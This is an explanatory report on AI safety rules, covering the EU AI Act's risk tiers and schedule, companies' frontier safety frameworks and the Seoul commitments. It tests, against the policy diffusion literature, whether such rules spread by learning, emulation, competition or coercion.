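# Do AI Safety Rules Spread by Learning or by Emulation, and Does It Matter?

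## What the rules are and what is in dispute

AI safety rules are laws and published company policies that aim to prevent harm by setting conditions on how people may build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Most are recent, and a few served as templates for the rest. The European Union passed the first comprehensive AI law in 2024, and other governments, including South Korea's, have since passed laws with similar features. Anthropic, an American AI developer, published the first company policy on catastrophic risks from its own models in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since published such policies.

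The dispute is about why adopters take up a rule someone else wrote, and whether their reason affects what happens afterwards. An adopter may have learned that the rule works, or it may simply want to resemble those who already have it, which political scientists call emulation.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a risk-tiered rule, meaning that it sets heavier duties for AI systems whose use could do more harm. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels. The act bans nine practices at the top level, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or character. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, are legal under conditions. Limited-risk systems carry a duty of openness, so a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems count as minimal risk and carry no new duties. The law firm CMS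 gives spam filters as an example.

The tier depends on what a system is for. Software that classifies documents is in the lowest tier when it files invoices but in the high-risk tier when it ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. Or its use may be on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, which include education, employment, policing and border control. If a provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) concludes that its system falls within a listed area but poses no significant risk, it must write down its reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it.

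Most of the duties on high-risk systems fall on providers. Before sale, a provider must put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An independent body must carry out the check for some types of system. The provider must also run a quality management system, register the system in an EU database, report serious incidents, and repeat the assessment after any substantial change. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign a suitably equipped person to oversee it, and tell people when they use it to help make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

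Providers cannot easily meet these duties by reading the act alone. It requires "accuracy", for example, but largely leaves it to technical standards to specify how to measure it. A provider that follows the official European standards is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by August 2025. The bodies missed that deadline, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the act.

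The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. Its preamble attributes the delay to the missing standards and authorities. The revised schedule, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, is as follows.

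| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed sensitive uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
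| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Any government that has already copied the EU's high-risk tier therefore did so before anyone could observe the duties' effects.

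In addition to the tiers, the act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Some companies had begun to address much the same issues in their own policies.

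### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) divides such a policy into two parts. First, the company states in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to develop further or release without extra protection. Second, it commits to adding that protection or, if the protection looks insufficient, to holding the model back. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these promises "if-then commitments" and finds that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can act autonomously.

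The rule on hacking in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly precise example. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a standard matching that level. At the level below, High, development may continue under security controls, but safeguards against misuse must be in place before release.

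In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold. It tightened security, set monitors to watch for risky actions during training and testing, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. It did not announce a halt to the whole project. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether the rules required one, because OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached the threshold, and a required halt lasts only until suitable safeguards are specified. OpenAI also sets the threshold and decides when safeguards suffice, under the oversight of a committee of its board.

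Other frameworks attach softer consequences. Bengio and colleagues summarise the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework as requiring a detailed assessment and an independent committee's approval for a model with the highest risk score. Companies can also rewrite these documents. The person who led Anthropic's 2026 revision acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to drop key commitments by revising the policy, though readers could easily have taken it for a binding promise to pause.

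Governments encouraged the practice at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) began with sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Google and China's Zhipu.ai, and had gained more by February 2025. The text, also kept in the policy archive AGORA (2024), commits each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. If no mitigation could do that, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories also agreed to put enough resources into the work, report publicly on it, and explain what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders play in checking it. The commitments are voluntary, with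 no penalties and no named inspector, and the companies set their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate".

Lawmakers have since turned parts of this into legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (OpenAI, 2026).

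### Policy diffusion

Policy diffusion happens when the earlier choices of some governments or organisations influence the policy choice of another. It can also lead a government to reject a rule, for example when it sees a neighbour's law go wrong and decides not to have one.

Similar rules do not prove that governments influenced one another. Chatbots reached most countries within months of each other and raised much the same worries, so states with similar legal traditions may have responded in similar ways independently. The EU act, for example, classifies systems by their intended purpose, a method it takes from older EU product-safety law. A country with the same type of product-safety law could arrive at a similar scheme on its own.

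Diffusion differs from independent invention in that the later adopter would not have chosen the same rule at the same time if the earlier one had never acted. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. Timing is weak evidence, because a shared shock also produces a cluster of laws. Shared detail is stronger evidence. Many legislatures might decide independently that the largest models deserve special scrutiny, but a second law that set the threshold at exactly 10^25 operations would be hard to explain without the first.

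Sometimes an adopter acknowledges that others influenced its rules. OpenAI says its industry peers' updated frameworks helped shape its own. One footnote says that its adoption of two kinds of internal report parallels Anthropic's policy, and another says that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. These acknowledgments are good evidence of influence, but they don't show whether OpenAI adopted the measures because it had reason to think they worked or because it wanted to match its rivals.

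### The argument in four premises

The case against copied AI safety rules can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. AI safety rules spread mainly by emulation. Adopters take them up because of who has them, or because having them seems proper, whatever their effects.
2. Those who emulate lack the understanding needed to apply the rule.
3. Adopters without that understanding implement the rule hollowly. It is in force on paper, but practice departs from it or does little for its purpose.
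4. A hollow rule is worse than what the adopter would otherwise have had.

If all four hold, the spread of AI safety rules usually does harm. A rise in the number of countries with AI laws or companies with safety frameworks would then be bad news. Governments and campaigners who press others to adopt such rules would do better to help them understand the rules, and to discourage adoption until they do.

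Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Most adopters may be learning or responding to trade pressure, in which case the argument applies only to a minority of cases. Emulators may not understand a rule when they adopt it, but later hire people who do. A government may understand a rule perfectly and still leave it hollow because it cannot pay inspectors, in which case it needs money and its motive for adopting the rule hardly matters. The fourth premise also depends on what the adopter would otherwise have had. A hollow law might be better than no law but worse than one the legislature would have written itself three years later.

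The premises also describe only tendencies, so the share of adoptions the argument covers shrinks with each step. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of adoptions are emulation, 70% of emulators lack the understanding, 70% of those implement the rule hollowly, and 70% of the resulting rules leave the adopter worse off. The argument then accounts for harm in 24% of all adoptions (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the four shares were equal, each would have to exceed about 84% for the argument to account for harm in more than half of all adoptions.

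To test the first premise, the next two sections define learning and emulation and explain how to tell both from competition and coercion. Later sections on national AI laws and frontier-model commitments cover the evidence on how AI rules have spread. Testing the second and third premises, on understanding and hollow implementation, requires rules with a longer record than any AI law has, so the report examines environmental and data-protection law. It then covers the direct test of whether the reason for adoption predicts a hollow result. The fourth premise depends on when a copied rule is better than none, which the report discusses just before the conclusion.

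## Learning and emulation defined

Testing the first premise, that AI safety rules spread mainly by emulation, requires knowing how emulation differs from learning. The two can look identical from outside, because a government that has studied its neighbour's law closely and one that merely admires the neighbour may pass much the same text in the same year.

### The action and the actor

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, a study of antismoking laws in American cities, Shipan and Volden (2008) distinguish learning from emulation by what the adopter pays attention to. A government that is learning looks at how others came to adopt the policy, whether it worked, and what happened politically afterwards. Emulation focuses instead on the other government, and the adopter copies what it did in order to look like it. In their examples, a child who sees someone get burned on a stove and keeps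 away from it is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did, without considering the landing, is emulating.

They call emulation "imitation" and expect it mostly from small cities, which may copy larger, richer and more cosmopolitan ones in the hope of being as well regarded.

A pure learner would adopt a successful rule from any country, but not a rule that had failed. A pure emulator would adopt even a failed rule from a country it admired, and would pass over a successful rule from one it did not. Most real adopters are presumably somewhere in between.

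Both definitions concern why an adopter chooses a rule and leave open how well it understands the rule. A government that decides to have an AI law because respected countries have one is an emulator, even if it then hires excellent lawyers to study those countries' laws line by line. Defining emulators as ignorant would make the argument's second premise true by definition, when it is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

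Learners may care about something other than whether a policy solves the problem. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, describes American state officials learning from one another how to insure poor children cheaply, but adds that lawmakers can also learn that a policy helps them win re-election. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, reports finding both kinds of learning in his study of cuts to unemployment benefits in rich countries. Right-wing governments responded more to how the cuts had affected other governments' electoral fortunes, while left-wing governments responded more to the cuts' policy results.

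Learning about political gains can spread a policy that solves no problem. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, describe how bans on the burqa spread in Switzerland. The canton of Ticino, where almost the only people wearing burqas were rich tourists from the Middle East, approved a ban with 65.4% of the vote. Politicians in other cantons soon proposed their own. They had learned that the ban was popular, which is a real consequence but doesn't show that there was a problem to solve. An AI law could spread in the same way if it won votes. From here on, "learning" without a qualifier means learning how a rule affects the problem it addresses.

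### Updating on evidence

The ideal learner in this literature is Bayesian. Such a learner starts with a probability that a policy works (the prior) and uses Bayes' rule to revise it when evidence arrives. Gilardi gives the example of smoking bans. Some officials expect a ban to reduce smoking, and others expect people to smoke just as much somewhere else. Since none of them can be sure, they should all revise their views when they see figures from countries that already have a ban. How much they revise them depends on how consistent the figures are and how firm their initial opinions were.

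The formula is Bayes' rule:

P(works | evidence) = P(works) × P(evidence | works) ÷ [P(works) × P(evidence | works) + P(fails) × P(evidence | fails)]

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 0.4 chance that an AI rule works, and hears that another country has adopted it. If countries are just as likely to adopt a useless rule as a useful one, the news carries no information and the minister should stay at 0.4. Later the other country reports a good result. Results are noisy, so suppose a good one has probability 0.7 if the rule works and 0.3 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the minister's estimate should rise to 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.18), or about 0.61.

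The table gives the minister's new belief after various kinds of news, starting from 0.4 each time. All the numbers are invented.

| News from abroad | Chance of this news if the rule works | Chance if it does not | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, by a country that did not check whether the rule works | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Adoption, by a country that did some checking | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
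| One good result | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Good results in two countries, independently | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| One bad result | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.22 |

Adoption alone is some evidence that a rule works, unless the adopter's decision had nothing to do with whether it works. It is especially strong evidence when the adopter had reason to dislike the policy. Gilardi cites Jensen and Lindstädt's finding that rich countries were more likely to cut corporate taxes after left-wing governments abroad had done so. Right-wing governments might cut taxes out of conviction, but a left-wing government that does so has presumably seen some evidence for it.

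Covadonga Meseguer, whose work Gilardi also describes, tested whether governments behave like this. She calculated what a Bayesian government would have believed about several market reforms, including privatisation and the opening of capital markets. She measured success by economic growth, and used both the average and the variability of results in each country, its region and the world. Governments were more likely to adopt the reforms that the calculation favoured. The results were not entirely consistent across policies, though, and a government could fit the pattern without making any such calculation.

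Other research finds a rougher kind of learning. Kurt Weyland, a political scientist who studied pension reform in Latin America, argues that officials rely on the same mental shortcuts that psychologists have found in ordinary people. These include availability, which is giving striking examples too much weight, and representativeness, which is generalising from too few cases. Chile privatised its pensions in 1981, in an unusually bold reform, and national savings rose sharply. Other Latin American governments judged the reform a success, and many adopted something similar. The rise in savings later turned out to be mostly due to other causes, and private pensions were much harder to run than expected.

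The governments Weyland studied were wrong, but they were still learning, because they adopted the reform based on what they believed it had done in Chile. Researchers call this bounded learning. It matters for the argument about AI rules because it shows that a government can misunderstand a policy and still be learning from it.

Governments may also ignore evidence that does not suit them. A Bayesian minister with a firm prior can be hard to persuade, and one who began at 0.1 would rise only to 0.21 after one good result, but a Bayesian has to count evidence in both directions. *Learning From Others* (Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet, 2009) summarises research by Lee and Strang in which governments did not do this when considering cuts to public employment. Evidence that shrinking the public sector went with strong economic performance encouraged governments to make cuts, while evidence that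 it went with weak performance had no effect.

### Outcomes and designs

A government can learn from another's rule by looking at what it did once in force (outcome learning) or at how it was drafted (design learning). Design learning is possible as soon as there is a text to read. For example, an official who reads a foreign law and sees that its testing procedure would catch a certain kind of fault has learned something about the law's likely effects, even if nobody has yet run a test.

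The spread of a hospital payment method is an example of design learning. Under the method, a hospital receives a fixed sum for each patient according to the diagnosis, instead of being reimbursed afterwards for such things as beds and length of stay. Researchers at Yale developed the best-known version, and the US government adopted it in 1983 for Medicare, its health insurance programme for the elderly. Gilardi and colleagues recount that the link to Medicare was a drawback elsewhere, because Medicare's revisions of the patient categories concentrated on problems of old age. Spain, Portugal and Italy took an existing version. France, the Nordic countries and Australia adapted one to their needs, and Germany then imported the Australian version and changed it again. Austria, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom tried out existing versions, rejected them and wrote their own.

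Venezuela's list of foreign tax havens is an example of copying without any design learning. According to Gilardi, the political scientist Jason Sharman found that Venezuela had copied Mexico's legislation so literally that the text referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and to the Mexican constitution. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it was on Mexico's list. These errors show that nobody had read the text very carefully, but they don't prove that Venezuela was emulating Mexico, since its officials may only have wanted to save time.

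Outcome learning is harder. Shipan and Volden write that policymakers "cannot learn about policies that have not yet been tried", and that they learn more when several governments try a policy and when it affects more people. A government that copies the EU's high-risk duties before they take effect can learn from their design but not yet from their results. It could still learn from the results of older laws similar to the AI Act, such as product-safety rules, though it would have to judge how similar they are.

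Frontier safety frameworks have been in force for longer, but they are meant to prevent disasters that are rare even without them. Suppose a framework that works cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. A company that thought there was a 40% chance the framework works would raise that to only 40.2% after a year without a disaster. A company can learn more from intermediate results, such as whether a rival's tests found dangerous capabilities before release, if the rival publishes them.

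### Two studies that found learning from success

Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, examined changes that American states made to their health insurance programmes for poor children between 1998 and 2001. (What the subtitle calls "emulating success" is learning in the terms used here.) Each observation was a pair of states in a given year, one the possible source of a policy and the other the possible recipient, which gives up to 2,450 observations a year. Volden recorded whether the recipient changed its programme in a way that brought it closer to the source's. He could then test whether states moved towards programmes that had worked, and not merely towards those of their neighbours.

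States were more likely to copy a programme if the share of poor children without insurance had fallen where it was in force. Success had more influence when the change would lower a programme's costs than when it would raise them, and when legislatures made the change rather than administrative agencies. The finding about legislatures is a little surprising, since one might expect agencies, with their professional staff, to be better at recognising what works.

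States also tended to copy others that resembled them in politics, population and budget. That could be learning, because a policy that works in a similar state is more likely to work at home, but it could equally be emulation of peers. The evidence for learning is that states responded to success, which they would have had no reason to do if they only wanted to resemble their peers.

The hospital payment study extended the question to whole countries. Gilardi and colleagues traced when 19 rich countries introduced or revised the fixed-payment system between 1980 and 2005, for a total of 369 observations, roughly one per country per year. Governments wanted the system mainly to control costs. For each country and year, the researchers therefore worked out whether a diligent official looking abroad would have seen public health spending grow more slowly over the previous five years in countries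 with longer experience of the system. They gave this evidence more weight when the relationship was statistically more certain, as a Bayesian would.

In the simplest version of the analysis, foreign results had no detectable effect on reform. An effect appeared only when the researchers allowed it to change over time. In 1985, foreign results made no difference. By 2000, a country was about 20 times as likely to reform when foreign experience pointed to a marked fall in spending as when it pointed to a marked rise.

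The researchers had predicted the opposite, that learning would matter less as the system became fashionable. They plausibly explain the reversal by noting that early evidence came from one or two countries that might have been unusual, so it made sense to wait for more. But they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and 19 countries is a small sample. The study also inferred learning from a match between the timing of reforms and the state of the evidence, rather than observing it directly. That match did hold under several changes in method, including a strict control for the timing of reforms in general.

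Both studies concern policies with a result that officials could measure within a few years, either the number of uninsured children or health spending. Even so, the hospital study assumed that a country needed about five years to get halfway to full use of the new system and about ten to nearly finish. If high-risk AI duties take as long to put into practice, officials will not have firm evidence about them until well into the 2030s.

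### Emulation as conformity

Shipan and Volden's small city wants to resemble a particular big one. Sociologists describe a broader kind of emulation, in which an adopter conforms to a general idea of what a proper government or company has. Gilardi explains it using the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen's distinction between a "logic of consequences", in which people choose by comparing likely results, and a "logic of appropriateness", in which they ask what someone in their position ought to do.

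Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave a classic account of such conformity in 1983, when they asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, a process they called institutional isomorphism. Part of their answer was that organisations compete for legitimacy as well as for customers and resources, so an organisation can gain from looking legitimate even if it works no better. They distinguished three pressures to conform. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other powerful bodies, and normative pressure from professions whose members share the same training. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because an organisation that does not know what works models itself on others that seem more legitimate or successful.

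Mimetic isomorphism could easily affect AI developers. A new company may have no good way to tell which safety measures will prevent a catastrophe, but it can see what the best-known companies publish. A document with the same headings will look responsible to investors and regulators. Determining whether companies behave this way requires evidence about particular frameworks.

John Meyer and his colleagues applied a similar idea to states. In their view, much of what national governments do follows worldwide models of what a modern state should be, which spread through international organisations, professions and shared culture in what they call "world society". According to Gilardi's summary, research in this tradition found that until the 1930s, national circumstances largely explained when women gained the vote, but that international influence mattered more afterwards. Votes for women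 eventually became a standard feature of a modern state, which shows that emulation can spread good policies.

If norms work like this, emulation should grow stronger as a policy spreads. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who study international norms, put the tipping point at roughly a third of potential adopters, after which states come under social pressure to conform. Gilardi adds that the burden of proof shifts from supporters, who at first have to show that a policy is needed, to opponents, who later have to explain why their country should be the exception.

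The hospital payment study tested a version of this idea and found that learning grew stronger instead. By contrast, research on independent central banks, which Gilardi and colleagues cite, attributes their spread more to what they symbolised than to their economic results. The findings may differ because hospital payment is technical, with little symbolic value and a fairly clear measure of success. AI safety rules attract far more public attention and have no agreed measure of success, so by this reasoning they are more likely to spread by emulation. This argument is only an analogy and does not replace direct evidence.

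A government can emulate deliberately, adopting a rule because it calculates that doing so will improve its reputation. Heinze (2011), in *Mechanism-Based Thinking on Policy Diffusion*, gives the example of Ukraine, which joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1994 to gain a better international reputation. An emulator's reason for adopting a rule has nothing to do with whether the rule achieves its purpose. If the expected reward is trade or aid instead of good standing, the case is closer to competition or coercion.

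### Informational cascades

The distinction is hardest to apply to an adopter who copies a rule because many others have adopted it, but does so to get the right answer. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that such copying can be rational and still lead everyone to the wrong choice.

In a simple model, governments decide one after another whether to adopt a rule that is as likely to work as not. Each gets private advice that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier governments decided but not the advice they received. The first government follows its advice, so the second can infer that advice from the first's decision. If the two governments' advice conflicts, it cancels out, and we assume the second government follows its own.

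Suppose the first two governments both adopt the rule. The third can infer that both received favourable advice. If its own advice is unfavourable, it has two pieces of evidence for the rule and one against, all equally reliable. The unfavourable piece cancels one of the favourable ones, which leaves a 0.7 chance that the rule works, so the third government should adopt the rule despite its own advice.

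The fourth government is in the same position. It learns nothing from the third, which would have adopted the rule whatever advice it received, so it too should follow the first two. The same is true of every later government, so fifty adoptions may reflect only two pieces of advice. This is an informational cascade, in which each government rationally ignores what it privately knows, and later governments therefore learn nothing from its decision.

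If the rule does not work, the chance that the first two governments were both misled is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the original model, a government with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin, which raises the chance that the first two both adopt a useless rule to 0.195. A cascade can also start later, after the first two have disagreed. By the original formula, every government eventually adopts a useless rule about 25% of the time. If governments could see one another's advice as well as their decisions, later ones would pool all of it and almost certainly reach the right answer.

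Researchers disagree about whether cascades count as learning or emulation. Heinze lists herding, a closely related idea, under emulation, together with mimetic isomorphism. He acknowledges that emulation overlaps with learning by shortcuts and that some authors doubt emulation is a separate mechanism. By contrast, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of research, defines social learning to include changes of belief that come from watching what others do. Shipan and Volden also count it as consistent with learning when policymakers treat a policy's wide adoption, without later repeal, as a sign that it works.

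A cascade counts as learning here. The third government adopts the rule because the earlier adoptions raised its estimate that the rule works. It cares who the earlier adopters were only insofar as their advice was reliable, and it gains nothing from resembling them. DiMaggio and Powell's mimetic organisation is ambiguous by the same test. It is learning if it copies a successful rival because the rival probably knows what works, but emulating if it does so to share in the rival's good name.

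Learning and emulation should also respond differently to new evidence. A cascade rests on so little information that public evidence can break it, even if that evidence is slightly weaker than one government's private advice. Conformity is harder to break because the desire to conform grows stronger as more people join. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a village in New Mexico as a possible example of a cascade that broke. A new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. It fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. If governments drop or amend a copied AI rule soon after an unfavourable evaluation, they were probably learning. If they keep it regardless, emulation becomes more likely, although inertia would look much the same.

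A pure cascade, in which governments see only one another's decisions, is probably rare, because real governments also read one another's impact assessments and talk to one another's officials. But a government in a nearly pure cascade learns only that a rule probably works. It may not know how the rule works, what it costs to enforce or which parts matter most, and in that respect it may be no better prepared than an emulator. The lack of understanding described in the argument's second premise could therefore affect some learners too, and replacing emulation with learning would not necessarily fix it.

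## Competition, coercion and the problem of telling mechanisms apart

A government may copy an AI law so that its companies can sell one product at home and abroad, or because a stronger trading partner insisted. In either case, it need not have learned anything about the law's effects or want to resemble anyone. These cases matter because the first premise concerns emulation's share of all adoptions. Suppose that out of 100 adoptions, 40 are emulation, 25 are learning, and 35 are responses to trade or pressure. Emulation is then the most common mechanism but accounts for fewer than half of the adoptions. Evidence that 75 of the adopters learned nothing would not prove that all 75 were emulating.

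### Competition and coercion

Competition means adopting or avoiding a rule because rivals' rules affect one's own economic position. In the standard example, a government cuts its tax rates because other governments' cuts might draw investment away. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, also cite a finding that countries were more likely to liberalise their international economic policies after their trade competitors did.

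Competition can loosen rules or tighten them. Shipan and Volden note that American states have an incentive to cut welfare benefits to avoid attracting claimants from less generous states. But governments can also gain from matching one another, as when they build compatible infrastructure. By the same reasoning, a government might delay an AI law for fear that developers will move elsewhere, or copy a large neighbour's law so that its companies need to meet only one set of rules.

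Coercion means adopting a rule because a stronger party imposes it or attaches rewards or penalties to it. The US federal government, for example, got states to lower speed limits and raise the drinking age by threatening to withhold highway money. Between countries, the classic case is conditionality, in which the stronger party offers something valuable if the weaker one changes its laws. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2022), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, give the example of the European Union, which makes membership or access to its market depend on such changes. They distinguish this from a powerful state imposing its wishes, because the EU's conditions rest on legal agreements and reflect what a common market needs to function.

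Researchers disagree about whether coercion is a form of diffusion. Maggetti and Gilardi exclude it because they take diffusion to mean the spread of policies without a central coordinator. This report includes it because a coerced government's choice still depends on what others chose earlier, and because leaving it out would make emulation look more common than it is.

The difference between competition and coercion can be small. If foreign companies must follow EU rules to sell in the EU, and their home government copies those rules to make compliance easier for them, that is competition, since nobody asked the government to legislate. If the EU offers easier trade only to countries with equivalent laws, that is coercion, because the EU is rewarding adoption.

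### The Brussels Effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularised the term "Brussels Effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, summarises its two causes as the size of the EU's consumer market and the EU's reputation as a regulator. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere, as Apple and Google did with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In its de jure form, other governments pass laws like the EU's. The GDPR inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, for example.

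Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tried to forecast both forms for the EU AI Act, working from the European Commission's 2021 draft. A company facing a strict EU rule can leave the European market, make a separate version for it, or sell the compliant version everywhere. They expect the third choice when five conditions hold:

- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it.
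- The EU rule is stricter than rules elsewhere.
- The EU has the expertise and the will to write good rules and enforce them.
- Customers will not desert the product if compliance makes it somewhat dearer or worse.
- Keeping two versions is expensive.

The last condition depends largely on how early in development a rule takes effect. A rule about training data can force a company to build and maintain two systems almost from the start, so it may be cheaper to use the compliant data everywhere. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself affects only the interface, which a company can easily change from one country to the next. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought a de facto effect particularly likely for medical devices and some software that manages workers, and less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where companies already tailor products to each country. They also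 noted that the draft's rules on representative data could make a de facto effect less likely. If those rules encouraged companies to train on European data for European users, companies would have to make separate versions anyway.

A company that sells one compliant version worldwide does so to save money and need not admire the EU or believe the rule works. The rule spreads this way without any government outside the EU adopting it, so a count of countries with AI laws would miss the de facto effect.

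For the de jure effect, Siegmann and Anderljung propose four channels. The table matches each to the mechanisms defined above.

| Channel | What happens | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | A government copies the EU rule voluntarily, expecting it to serve its own goals | Learning or emulation |
| Multilateralism | The EU's approach enters international standards, agreements or informal talks | Learning, emulation or competition |
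| De facto | Companies that already follow the EU rule lobby for it at home, and adopting it costs them little | Competition |
| Conditionality | The EU attaches trade or treaty benefits to adoption | Coercion |

Siegmann and Anderljung link the blueprint channel to Shipan and Volden's learning and imitation, but they separate the two by timing. They say a government learns if it adopts a rule that has proved successful, and imitates if it adopts the rule before anyone has data on its success. By that standard, every government that has copied the EU's high-risk duties so far is an imitator, because the duties do not yet apply. That would make the first premise nearly true by definition for this part of the law, and would misclassify any government that learned from the rule's design.

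Rules spread through multilateral bodies, which governments can use for various reasons. The OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries signed, included many of the concepts in the EU's ethics guidelines. Officials who meet in such a body may exchange evidence, come to share a view of what a responsible government does, or want compatible standards for their exporters.

There is less evidence for the de facto channel than one might expect, given that a multinational already bearing the cost of EU rules would like its domestic rivals to bear it too. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear past case involving an EU rule, a scheme for environmental management. European companies subject to the scheme worked with the green movement to spread it, and an international standard modelled on it followed in 1996. The heads of Alphabet and Apple and a top Microsoft executive have called for American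 privacy legislation similar to the GDPR, but it is hard to tell how much lobbying followed.

Conditionality helped spread the GDPR, because the EU lets personal data flow more freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that AI rules would contain a comparable provision. They expected the blueprint channel to be the most influential, with multilateralism also important. If they were right, most copying of the AI Act runs through channels compatible with both learning and emulation, and telling the two apart requires examining individual cases.

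Crum doubts that the AI Act will have a Brussels Effect on the scale of the GDPR's, partly because nobody yet knows what the risks of AI are or which instruments work against them, and partly because the act is mostly procedural and leaves much open. Crum expects something closer to "experimentalist governance", in which independent governments facing the same uncertain problem watch one another's results and copy selectively. The EU would then copy from others as well as be copied. Crum's article is also a forecast, but it describes learning, and if it is accurate, the first premise is wrong.

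### Four mechanisms in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden tried to measure all four mechanisms in one set of data. Their data cover the years 1975 to 2000 and the 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000. They recorded each city's first law of each of three kinds: restrictions on smoking in government buildings, restrictions on smoking in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to cigarettes. Once a city adopted a policy, it left the data for that policy. This produced about 34,000 observations, one per city, policy and year, and the chance of adoption in an average observation was about 1.5%. The analysis controlled for other likely influences, such as a city's size, income and education and the share of smokers in its state.

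They measured learning, or more precisely the opportunity to learn, by the share of the state's population already living under a local law of the same kind. They measured emulation, which they call imitation, by whether the nearest larger city in the state (San Francisco, in Oakland's case) had adopted the policy.

Their measure of competition is based on restaurant owners' fear that smokers will eat in the next town. It divides the total population of all cities within ten miles that lack the policy by the city's own population. If neither has the policy, a town beside a city five times its size scores 5, while the city scores 0.2 because its restaurants have much less business to lose to the town.

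To measure coercion, they recorded whether the state had its own law on the subject and whether state law pre-empted (barred or limited) local ones. The tobacco industry lobbied for pre-emption to stop cities from going further than their states.

The table shows how each measure changed the odds that a city would adopt a policy in a given year. The last column follows from Shipan and Volden's published coefficients for their joint model, which estimates the effects of all the measures together.

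| Mechanism | Change in the measure | Odds of adoption, mechanism tested alone | Odds of adoption, all tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 percentage points more of the state's population covered | 49% higher | 38% higher |
| Competition | One standard deviation more people nearby without the policy | 33% lower | 26% lower |
| Imitation | Nearest bigger city has adopted | About three times as high | 58% higher |
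| Coercion | State has a similar law | 26% lower | 29% lower |
| Coercion | State pre-empts local laws | 94% lower | 94% lower |

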